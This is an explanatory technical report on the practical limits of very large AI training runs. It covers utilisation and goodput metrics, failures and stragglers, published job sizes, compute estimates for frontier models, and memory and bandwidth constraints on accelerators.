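# Using hundreds of thousands of accelerators in one AI training run: the limits set by memory, parallelism, networks and failures

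## How a large model is trained and how its use of hardware is measured

A large language model is a neural network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model predicts previously collected text, and after each round of predictions software adjusts the parameters to make the next round slightly better. Training runs on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The largest AI data centres now hold hundreds of thousands of these chips, but a data centre can divide them among many jobs. Whether a single training run can use several hundred thousand accelerators without wasting most of them is a harder question, because the chips in a training run depend very closely on one another.

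### One training step

Training proceeds in steps. At the start of each step, the cluster reads a batch, a fixed amount of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In a large run, the accelerators work in groups, each of which holds one full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the batch.

First comes the forward pass: each replica runs its tokens through the layers of the network and compares its predictions with the tokens that really came next. The size of the error is the loss. The backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers and computes a gradient, which gives for every parameter the direction and strength with which a small change would alter the loss. Since the replicas have read different text, their gradients differ, so they combine them over the network. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on keeping runs of more than 100,000 GPUs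 alive through failures, writes this as an average over N replicas:

ḡ = (1/N) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

Finally, the optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes, updates the model. Every replica applies the same averaged gradients, so all of them begin the next step with the same parameters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of about that size at Meta, in which one step takes around 20 seconds.

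Each step averages the gradients from all replicas, so no replica can start the next step until the slowest one has delivered its gradient. Engineers therefore call the method synchronous training. If 35 replicas finish in 20 seconds and one takes 25, the step takes 25 seconds and the 35 are idle for a fifth of it. Chips within a replica also wait for one another, because thousands of them exchange partial results, so one slow chip can delay the whole cluster.

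Problems on individual accelerators should affect a larger share of training steps as the number of accelerators grows. If, for illustration, each accelerator independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a problem during a given step, at least one problem would occur in about 8 per cent of steps with 8,192 accelerators and in about 95 per cent with 294,912.

The best public measurements are more encouraging, though they come from much smaller jobs. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used timing records from 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, to simulate how fast each job would have run if equal pieces of work had always taken equal time. Each job used at least 128 GPUs. Slow workers made 42.5 per cent of the jobs at least 10 per cent slower, and in the worst cases wasted 45 per cent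 of a job's resources. Larger jobs did not lose more than smaller ones. Faulty machines caused little of the delay. More of it came from layers divided unevenly among the chips, texts of unequal length, and Python pausing to clear unused memory at different times on different machines. Engineers can fix much of this. For example, the AI company Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes switching off the automatic memory clean-up and running it on all chips together every 50 steps. Only 3.6 per cent of the ByteDance jobs used 5,000 GPUs or more, so the result about job size is weak evidence about runs on 300,000 GPUs.

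Some methods remove the waiting by letting the replicas fall out of sync. Lin and colleagues note that these methods change how the model learns, and that few teams adopt them for fear of a worse model. If an accelerator fails instead of just running slowly, the average can't be computed at all. In most systems every chip then stops, and the run restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state.

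### Counting the arithmetic

To say how much of a cluster goes to waste, one first needs to know how much work the training itself requires. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass costs twice as much. For every matrix of parameters it has to compute two things, the gradient of the parameters themselves and the signal to hand back to the layer before, and How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows that each takes as many operations as the forward multiplication did. Two and four make six. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the rule that the field still uses:

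training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text needs 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Nvidia's B300 chip has a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so one chip running at its peak throughout would need about 15 hours. No chip sustains its peak for a whole run, and at 45 per cent of peak the job takes 33 hours.

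The rule leaves out the computation for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the text. This computation grows with the length of the text. By the textbook's formula, attention in a model with layers 8,192 numbers wide adds about 6 per cent to the rest of the computation for texts of 4,096 tokens, and equals the rest at around 65,000 tokens. The omission hardly matters for most pre-training, the long first phase on general text.

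A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks, called experts, in each of its layers and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameter count in the rule should therefore include only the active parameters, those that a single token passes through.

Beam, the model in Reflection AI's report, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Using the total parameter count would overstate the work by a factor of about 21.

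### Utilisation

Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, compares the arithmetic that the model needs with the arithmetic that the hardware could do at its peak, while training is running:

MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (accelerators × peak FLOP/s)

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, calculates the same ratio using the combined peak of all chips in the run. The Meta team reports about 450 trillion FLOP/s from each of its H100 GPUs. The H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is about 989 trillion FLOP/s, so the MFU is roughly 45 per cent if the 450 trillion counts only arithmetic the model needs.

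The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a great deal of memory, so many runs discard some and compute them again. Hardware FLOP utilisation counts this repeated work, but model FLOP utilisation (MFU) does not. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports step times for a model with a trillion parameters on 512 GPUs. A step took 94.4 seconds when the chips recomputed everything, and 71.5 seconds when they recomputed only the parts that need little computation. The paper reports 56.3 per cent MFU and 57.0 per cent hardware utilisation for the faster version. For the slower version, a rough estimate from the step times, counting one extra forward pass, gives 43 per cent MFU and about 57 per cent hardware utilisation. Hardware utilisation was thus about the same in both versions, although one trained the model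 about a third faster.

MFU also depends on which peak rate is used as the divisor. Recent chips do 8-bit arithmetic at about twice their 16-bit rate, so a team that trains in 8-bit and divides by the 16-bit peak will report about twice the MFU it would get by dividing by the 8-bit peak. Reflection AI and *CCL-Bench 1.0* divide by the 16-bit peak.

### Goodput

MFU covers only the time when the run is training. Goodput is the share of total wall-clock time spent on steps that survive in the finished model. It excludes time spent detecting a failure, restarting the software and loading a checkpoint, as well as time spent on steps that the chips completed after the last checkpoint and then lost. In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues at Google apply the same test, crediting a job only with progress that a checkpoint has saved. They warn against treating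 a busy chip as a productive one.

Sources use different terms for this quantity. The Meta team calls it effective training time. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) uses the term effective training time ratio, and uses goodput for a narrower count of wasted compute. Even under one definition, the result depends on which time is counted. Reflection AI reports 77 per cent goodput for Beam's 21.9 days of pre-training, but that period includes 1.7 days when the company was using the cluster for something else. Excluding those days raises the figure to about 83 per cent.

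Multiplying the two measures gives what a cluster really delivers:

useful FLOP/s = accelerators × peak FLOP/s × MFU × goodput

Beam's training run used 6,144 chips, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 21.9 days at 18 per cent MFU and 77 per cent goodput. From these figures, the formula gives about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is decent agreement for rounded figures. The agreement depends on using the right MFU. Reflection AI also reports 21 per cent for steady running, and with that figure the formula's result is more than a quarter higher than the rule's. The 18 per cent figure includes the slow period after each restart, when the run typically took 34 minutes to return to 90 per cent of its normal speed. Goodput does not include this loss because the chips were training during that time.

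### Good on one measure, bad on the other

Salpekar and colleagues calculate that goodput on about 100,000 GPUs is 44 per cent if every chip has to stop and restart after a failure, and 80 per cent if only the replica with the broken part drops out while the others carry on. Both figures are based on an estimated failure rate and short tests of recovery, not on months of training. The table lists them beside Beam.

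| Run | MFU | Goodput | Useful share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 98,000 GPUs, all restart together | 45% | 44% | 20% |
| Meta, same GPUs, only the failed replica restarts | 45% | 80% | 36% |
| Beam, 6,144 GPUs, whole pre-training run | 18% | 77% | 14% |
| Beam, last fifth of the steps | 21% | 92% | 19% |

The first and last rows end up almost level for opposite reasons. Meta's chips are efficient while they are working, but for more than half the time they make no lasting progress. Beam's lose little time to interruptions in that last stretch, but do about a fifth of the arithmetic they are capable of. Looking at only efficiency or only lost time would therefore be misleading. The 19 per cent is slightly too high, because it uses the MFU from steady running.

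Even the well-tuned trillion-parameter test above stayed below 60 per cent of peak, so a run at 36 per cent could not have gained all of the remaining 64 per cent. A smaller run is a fairer comparison. Meta's recurring job on 32,000 GPUs had 95 to 97 per cent effective training time, which at the same 45 per cent MFU would be about 43 per cent of peak. Compared with that, a 100,000-GPU run at 36 per cent of peak gets a sixth less output from each chip, and one at 20 per cent gets less than half as much.

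A hypothetical run of 294,912 accelerators, arranged as 36 replicas of 8,192, would do the work of more than 58,000 chips running at peak speed if its utilization were 20 per cent, and more than 106,000 if it were 36 per cent. It is doubtful that a run three times the size of Meta's could sustain either percentage, because more chips mean more frequent failures.

MFU measures arithmetic rather than learning, so a sparse model such as Beam may score low and still be a sensible use of the chips if it learns as much from fewer operations. The operation count can also omit real work. When Reflection AI went on to train Beam on contexts of 512,000 tokens, the reported MFU fell to 7.7 per cent, but the company's formula excludes attention, which may be a large part of the chips' work at such lengths.

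### Where the time goes

Training runs lose time to memory limits, communication, idle waiting and failures. Slow memory leaves an accelerator waiting for data, and scarce memory forces it to recompute results it could not store. Communication adds time whenever chips cannot exchange data and calculate at once. In the 2022 recomputation study, going from one copy of a 530-billion-parameter model to eight lengthened the step from 37.8 to 39.2 seconds, with no attempt to overlap communication with calculation. Chips sit idle when they wait for the stragglers described above, or when they hold the later layers of a model and must wait for the earlier layers to finish. Memory limits, communication and idle waiting lower MFU, while failures mostly lower goodput.

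In practice the categories overlap. On Beam, Reflection AI found that a routine for rescaling numbers between layers took up so much of each chip that the communication software could not run at the same time. Engineers replaced the routine, which shortened each step by 10 per cent.

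## How large today's runs are, and how many accelerators a run needs

The size of an AI company's training effort can mean how many accelerators it owns or rents, how many are at one site, or how many work together in one synchronous job. Companies mostly announce the size of their fleets and sites. The waiting, communication and failures described above depend on the size of a single job, which is usually much smaller.

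### Companies, sites and jobs

Analysts often count a company's chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. The three companies' chips were spread across many sites, and many of them served users or ran experiments.

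The hypothetical run of 294,912 accelerators uses GB200-class chips, Nvidia's generation after the H100. Each has a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, two and a half times the H100's, so the run is equivalent to about 745,000 H100s. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had split 4 million H100-equivalents evenly, the run would have taken more than half of one company's share.

Budgets have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At an assumed $4 per accelerator-hour, 90 days of the hypothetical run would cost roughly $2.5 billion, or about 25% of what Anthropic spent in those three months. A leading company could probably pay for such a run if it thought the run would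 work.

The largest sites also have enough chips. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, as hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings, with about 1 million planned. When xAI announced its Grok 4 model in July 2025, it said its Colossus cluster had 200,000 GPUs. Amazon announced in October 2025 that Project Rainier, a cluster it built for Anthropic, had nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips.

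These are the sizes of clusters, not of jobs. Engineers at OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies write in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) that small teams manage several supercomputers, which run multiple training jobs at once. Prometheus also mixes two kinds of Nvidia hardware, and a third will arrive soon. The slowest chips usually limit the speed of a synchronous job, so engineers have good reason to keep each job on one kind of chip. Lee and colleagues write that the full million GPUs will function "in lockstep", which sounds like a single synchronous job, but they are describing a plan and may mean the phrase loosely.

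### Jobs on the public record

Large AI labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家. The public record of job sizes is therefore incomplete, and companies may well have run larger jobs than the ones below.

In early 2024 ByteDance described MegaScale, a system that trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 GPUs at 55 per cent MFU. Later that year Meta reported training a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters on 16,384 H100s, each doing 380 to 400 trillion FLOP/s. In 2025 Meta reported 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU for the largest Llama 4 model, using FP8, an 8-bit format, on 32,000 GPUs. If those GPUs were H100s, that is 39 per cent of their peak in 16-bit arithmetic but only 20 per cent of their peak in 8-bit.

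It is less clear how far Meta went beyond 32,000 GPUs, but it has probably run jobs on about 100,000. Salpekar and colleagues, who work at Meta, refer to their own experience of training at that scale and to production data from it. They also cite Llama 4 among the models that took training to between 100,000 and 200,000 GPUs. The other two works they cite for that range are articles about clusters, so the range may partly describe the size of sites rather than of single runs.

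Their paper gives details of two jobs, the recurring one on about 32,000 GPUs mentioned earlier and a test on 98,304 H100s spread over four buildings. The test divided the GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192, each holding a copy of a model with several trillion parameters. The 45 per cent MFU given earlier for Meta's GPUs assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but Salpekar and colleagues do not say which number format they used. Against the H100's 8-bit peak, the same 450 trillion FLOP/s per GPU would be only about 23 per cent. They ran the test only once, and briefly, but it shows that a job of this size can run at full speed and recover from a failure.

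OpenAI has run real training jobs of similar scale. Araujo and colleagues describe a production pre-training job on 50,000 GB200s and another pre-training job on 75,000 GPUs of an unspecified type. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes synchronous training across several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, in more than one data centre, but does not give the number of pods.

| Job | Accelerators | Number format | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | MFU | Goodput |
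|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, MegaScale, 2024 | 12,288 | 16-bit | – | 55% | – |
| Meta, Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | 380–400 | 38–41% | over 90% |
| Meta, largest Llama 4 model, 2025 | about 32,000 | 8-bit | 390 | 39% of 16-bit peak, 20% of 8-bit peak | – |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | – | – | – | 95–97% |
| OpenAI, production job | about 50,000 GB200 | – | – | – | – |
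| OpenAI, larger job | about 75,000 | – | – | – | – |
| Meta, short test | 98,304 H100 | – | about 450 | 45% if 16-bit | 80%, calculated |
| Meta, Muse Wonder, 2026 | – | – | – | – | over 85% |

Throughput per chip did not fall as Meta's jobs grew from 16,384 GPUs to 98,304. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the formats may too, but it suggests that a very large job can keep its chips about as busy as a smaller one while nothing breaks. The goodput column is more worrying. It shows 80 per cent for the 98,304-GPU test, even on the assumption that healthy replicas keep running when one fails.

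Comparing runs by chip count can also mislead when the chips differ. OpenAI's 50,000 GB200s have a combined 16-bit peak of about 1.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, nearly 30 per cent more than the 98,304 H100s in Meta's test. OpenAI's job could therefore do more training, although Meta's had more parts that could fail or hold up the rest. The hypothetical run has three times as many chips as Meta's test and more than seven times the peak FLOP/s.

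### What Prometheus adds

The most recent figures come from Prometheus, where Lee and colleagues report more than 85 per cent goodput in pre-training Muse Wonder, Meta's new frontier model, and more than 90 per cent in its reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. These figures are better evidence than a calculation from a short test because they come from training a real frontier model.

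Lee and colleagues report the goodput without saying how many GPUs worked on one job, so the job may not have used most of the site. Meta had an interruption about every 47,000 GPU-hours in these runs. At that rate, a job on 30,000 GPUs could lose about 14 minutes to each interruption and still reach 85 per cent goodput, while one on 100,000 could lose about four. The 98,304-GPU test lost about three minutes to one failure and recovery. These numbers are therefore consistent with a job of about 100,000 GPUs, or with one a third of that size. The article does not report 85 per cent goodput on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

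### Benchmarks on thousands of accelerators

The public benchmark MLPerf Training offers cleaner numbers, though its largest entries are still far smaller than frontier jobs. It measures how quickly a system can train a model to a target accuracy (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). In version 5.1, in November 2025, Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 405B in 10 minutes on 5,120 GPUs. In version 6.0, in June 2026, Nvidia used 8,192 GPUs and reported 7.07 minutes for the same model and 2.02 minutes for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) puts Nvidia's largest scale in the November 2026 round at 10,240 GPUs.

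Such short runs make a system look better than it would in a long one, because almost nothing has time to break. The Llama entry on 8,192 GPUs used about 965 GPU-hours. Meta's estimate of a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs equals one per 30,000 GPU-hours, and at that rate the Llama entry had only about a 3 per cent chance of a failure. The entry therefore shows how fast the system runs but almost nothing about goodput. The DeepSeek-V3 entry took about 276 GPU-hours, whereas DeepSeek reported 2.8 million GPU-hours, on older chips, for training the real model. A company can also rehearse a run of a few minutes many times, which is impossible with a three-month run.

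In another way, scaling is harder in the benchmark than in real training. The task stays small however many chips a company uses, so each added chip leaves less work for the others. When Nvidia went from 5,120 GPUs to 8,192, an increase of 60 per cent, speed rose by only about 41 per cent, although the hardware and software may also have changed between the rounds.

The effect looks stronger for DeepSeek-V3. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Vera Rubin Completes DeepSeek-V3 Training Benchmark in 4.14 Minutes* (2026) reports that result for 1,024 of Nvidia's newest chips, Vera Rubin. The previous generation took 2.02 minutes with 8,192 chips, and Nvidia (2026) gives Vera Rubin up to twice that generation's performance. If the factor is at most two on this benchmark, 1,024 of the older chips would have needed at most 8.3 minutes, so using eight times as many made the job at most about four times as fast.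 This is a rough estimate across two rounds of the benchmark. EconoTimes also reports about 97 per cent scaling efficiency in the November round, but any such percentage depends heavily on the sizes compared. A real frontier run has far more work to divide among its chips, so poor scaling on a two-minute task is weak evidence against using 300,000 chips for 90 days.

### How many accelerators a run needs

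The formula for useful FLOP/s in the previous section can be turned round to give the size of a run:

accelerators = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s × useful share of peak × seconds)

The calculations below assume a useful share of 40 per cent, which a run would reach with, say, 45 per cent MFU and 89 per cent goodput. This is optimistic, since the calculation for Meta's test gave 36 per cent at best. It simplifies the arithmetic because 40 per cent of a GB200's 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s per chip.

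At that rate, 294,912 GB200s deliver about 2.95 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. They would repeat the pre-training of Reflection AI's Beam in about three hours, reach 10²⁶ FLOPs in just under four days, and reach 2.3 × 10²⁷ in 90 days. If the useful share were only 20 per cent, the lower of the two figures for Meta's test, they would take nearly eight days to reach 10²⁶ and would reach about 1.1 × 10²⁷ in 90 days.

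The table gives estimates of how many GB200s a run needs at 40 per cent.

| Training compute | In 30 days | In 90 days | In 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOPs | 39,000 | 13,000 | 6,400 |
| 10²⁷ FLOPs | 386,000 | 129,000 | 64,000 |
| 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs | 887,000 | 296,000 | 148,000 |

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these include models that set performance records, and that Kaplan attributes the efficiency to fast progress in algorithms. The LessWrong user backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), following a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, that the figure covers both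 pre-training and reinforcement learning.

A model just under that limit would need about 13,000 GB200s for 90 days, not much more than the 12,288 older GPUs that ByteDance used for MegaScale. Kaplan's statement doesn't give the size of any job, since Anthropic may have used more chips for less time. But it shows that a company can train a frontier model without hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which weakens any argument that training runs must be as large as the data centres.

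In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" in Kaplan's statement leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Nesov guesses that the next pre-training run, which Anthropic has put off until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. That would need about 193,000 GB200s for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, or fewer chips of a newer kind. Nesov is an outsider, however, and has just lowered earlier estimates because of Kaplan's statement. Other companies may need more compute for an equally good model. IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though McCandlish has no access to their figures.

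### One large run or several smaller ones

A company with 294,912 accelerators at one site still has to decide whether to use them all to train one model. It could instead run nine jobs of 32,768 accelerators, each about the size of Meta's recurring job. At the 43 per cent of peak estimated earlier for that job, each would deliver about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in 90 days, which is more compute than was used to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. Together, the nine jobs would also do more useful arithmetic than a single run on all the accelerators at 36 or 20 per cent of peak.

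But nine separate runs would not produce the better model that a single large run could. The single run at 36 per cent would put about 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOPs into one model, seven or eight times as much as each of the nine would get. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) found that loss falls by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute when the model's size and data are well chosen. By that rule, the large run would end with a loss about 10 per cent lower. Other studies have found different rates, and a given drop in loss doesn't translate into a fixed gain in ability, so this estimate only illustrates the trade-off between a great deal of compute and a modest but otherwise unavailable improvement in prediction. Meta also wants the capacity of Prometheus for larger models and longer context windows than were practical before.

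According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies reportedly stopped seeing enough return on ever larger pre-training, and the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm this. But Radar Digital reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's pre-training loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025. Improvement in the models' measured capabilities has not sped up to match. Pre-training is clearly still improving, but much of the improvement may come from better algorithms.

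Reinforcement learning gives a company another use for its chips. Kaplan's published data include three Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, with almost the same pre-training loss. Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Small gaps mean little, because the companies measure loss on different data and the index scores come from different test set-ups. Still, a company that gave its whole cluster to pre-training for three months would have to postpone reinforcement learning, which has produced large gains.

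It would also have to postpone experiments. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research compute here means the chips used to test new ideas. If a large run took half of them and labour stayed the same, progress would slow by about 27 per cent, since 0.5^0.45 is about 0.73. That figure is only illustrative because the exponents are assumed, but Kaplan does credit algorithmic progress for Claude's low training compute. A company that cuts experiments to make room for a larger run may therefore miss discoveries that would have made the larger run unnecessary.

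This competition for chips has limited Meta's own testing. After their test on 98,304 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues fixed two faults that had lengthened the recovery, and they plan to repeat the test when 100,000 GPUs are free again. They also say they couldn't repeat their measurements of restart time to average out the noise, because experiments of that size use so many resources.

Large jobs can also help a company that wants many modest models, because the first ones are ready sooner. Suppose it wants nine models of 10²⁶ FLOPs each. If it trained them side by side at 43 per cent of peak, all nine would finish after about 33 days. If it used the whole cluster to train them one after another at 40 per cent of peak, the last would finish after about 35 days, but the first would be ready after four, and researchers could use what they learned from it in the next. If the whole cluster ran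 at only 20 per cent of peak, the first model would take nearly eight days and the whole series about 71.

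## Memory capacity and memory bandwidth on each accelerator

The estimates above assume that the model fits in the accelerators' memory and that the memory supplies data fast enough. An accelerator keeps its working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Adding accelerators to a run eases a shortage of memory capacity, because each one can hold less of the model, but it can make a shortage of bandwidth worse.

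### What has to fit

A parameter takes up far more memory during training than in a finished model. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gives a figure of 16 bytes per parameter for training with Adam and the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. Adam is an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every parameter.

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The parameter, in 16 bits | 2 |
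| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
| A second copy of the parameter, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Training keeps a second copy of the parameters in 32 bits because individual updates can be too small for the 16-bit format that Rajbhandari and colleagues describe. Just above 1, neighbouring values in that format are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a parameter would leave it unchanged. The 32-bit copy lets these small changes add up. In total, a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes 3 GB when finished but needs at least 24 GB during training, or 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this count.

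For a mixture-of-experts model, the compute rule counts only the active parameters, but memory has to hold every parameter because the next token may go to any expert. Reflection AI's Beam therefore needs about 8 TB of memory, although its active parameters alone would need less than 0.4 TB.

Salpekar and colleagues mention a model with 2 trillion parameters, which would take up 32 TB at 16 bytes per parameter. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, so the model would fill 400 of them. A GB200 has 192 GB, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*, so the model would need 167. NVIDIA lists 288 GB per GPU for Rubin, the newest generation, which reduces the number to 112.

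A replica in the hypothetical run has 8,192 GB200s, with almost 50 times the 32 TB of HBM that this model needs. In the ideal case, the chips would divide the 32 TB evenly, by methods that the next section describes, and each would hold about 3.9 GB. The chips also need room for activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass. Salpekar and colleagues report "significant memory pressure" even with replicas of thousands of GPUs.

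Activations can take more space than one might expect. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* derives a formula for the bytes in each layer:

activation memory per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s ÷ h)

Here s is the length of each text in tokens, b is the number of texts the chips process together, h is the layer's width, and a is the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, each with 96 heads. For one text of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives 2.9 GB per layer, or about 275 GB for the whole model. The part from attention grows with the square of the text's length.

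Spreading the layers over more chips does not always reduce the memory each chip needs for activations. In a common arrangement, the layers are divided among groups of chips, and each group passes its results to the next. To keep every group busy, the first group has to start new texts before earlier ones have come back for their backward pass, and it stores activations for all of them in the meantime. Doubling the number of groups halves the number of layers in the first group but doubles the number of texts it has in progress, so it needs as much memory for activations as before.

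Temporary copies and unusable gaps also take up memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues give the example of a 6 GB buffer for combining the gradients of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They also saw very large models run out of memory with more than 30 per cent still free, because the free space was split into pieces too small to use.

### Recomputing and offloading

A team that runs short of memory can discard activations and recompute them later. In full recomputation, the chips keep only the input to each layer, which reduces GPT-3's activations from 275 GB to about 5 GB. The chips must then repeat the forward pass, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. "Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models" (2022) reports that full recomputation increased training time by 30 to 40 per cent.

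Selective recomputation instead discards only the results inside attention, which take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to recompute. For GPT-3, this saves 70 per cent of the activation memory and adds 2.7 per cent to the arithmetic. On models of 530 billion and a trillion parameters, the extra time spent on recomputation fell from 36 per cent, when whole forward passes were repeated, to 2 per cent, partly because of a better way to divide the activations among chips. Widely used attention software such as FlashAttention now does this kind of recomputation automatically.

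The other option is offloading, which means moving data to the larger, slower memory attached to each server's CPU. Optimiser state suits this well because the GPU needs it only once per step. Salpekar and colleagues found that fetching 1 GB of it took about 60 milliseconds, or roughly 17 GB per second. An H100 reads its own HBM about 200 times faster.

The effect of fetching optimiser state on step time depends on how much each GPU has to fetch. At 12 bytes per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters has 24 TB of optimiser state. Divided evenly over 8,192 GPUs, that is 2.9 GB each. Fetching it takes under 0.2 seconds, less than 1 per cent of a 20-second step. A GPU that had to fetch 40 GB would need 2.4 seconds, or 12 per cent of the step if it could do nothing else meanwhile. Sending the updated state back would add to both times.

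A team can also run the optimiser on the CPU, so that only gradients and new parameters travel between the CPU and the accelerator. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting training speed, estimates that this frees nearly all the HBM that the optimiser state occupied, but adds transfers and slow updates on the CPU. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite earlier offloading systems in which transfers could take half the training time.

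Activations are harder to offload because there are more of them and the GPU needs them sooner. Usually, the GPU copies out one layer's activations while it calculates the next layer, so each layer takes as long as the slower of the two. For a layer as wide as GPT-3's, the forward calculation would take roughly 8 microseconds per token at 450 trillion FLOP/s. Copying the activations that remain stored under selective recomputation, about 0.4 MB per token, would take 25 microseconds at the speed Meta measured, so the GPU would spend most of its time waiting.

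On newer hardware, copying could take less time than the calculation. NVIDIA lists a speed of 1.8 TB per second for the link between one CPU and two Rubin GPUs, and up to 1.5 TB of memory for the CPU. If the link speed is the total for both directions, each GPU can send about 450 GB per second. Copying would then take about 1 microsecond per token, compared with 2 microseconds for the calculation at 45 per cent MFU. Real transfers will be slower than the listed peak, but they could take nearly twice as long and still finish within the calculation time.

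Low-overhead offloading may be useful because HBM is scarce. Nvidia is reportedly moving Rubin Ultra, the next version of the chip, from stacks of 12 memory chips to stacks of 8 as costs rise (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* reports test designs with as little as 192 GB, no more than a GB200 has.

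### How fast memory limits arithmetic

Even when everything fits, the processor has to read its data from HBM before it can calculate. What matters then is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations that a calculation performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. A chip's speed on a given calculation cannot exceed either of two limits:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

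Engineers call this the roofline model, after the shape of its graph, which slopes upwards while memory is the limit and goes flat at the chip's peak. The corner is at peak FLOP/s divided by memory bandwidth. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and reads 3.35 TB per second, so it needs about 295 operations per byte to reach its peak. A GB200, with 2,500 trillion FLOP/s and 8 TB per second, needs about 312. A calculation with fewer operations per byte is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic units would not speed it up.

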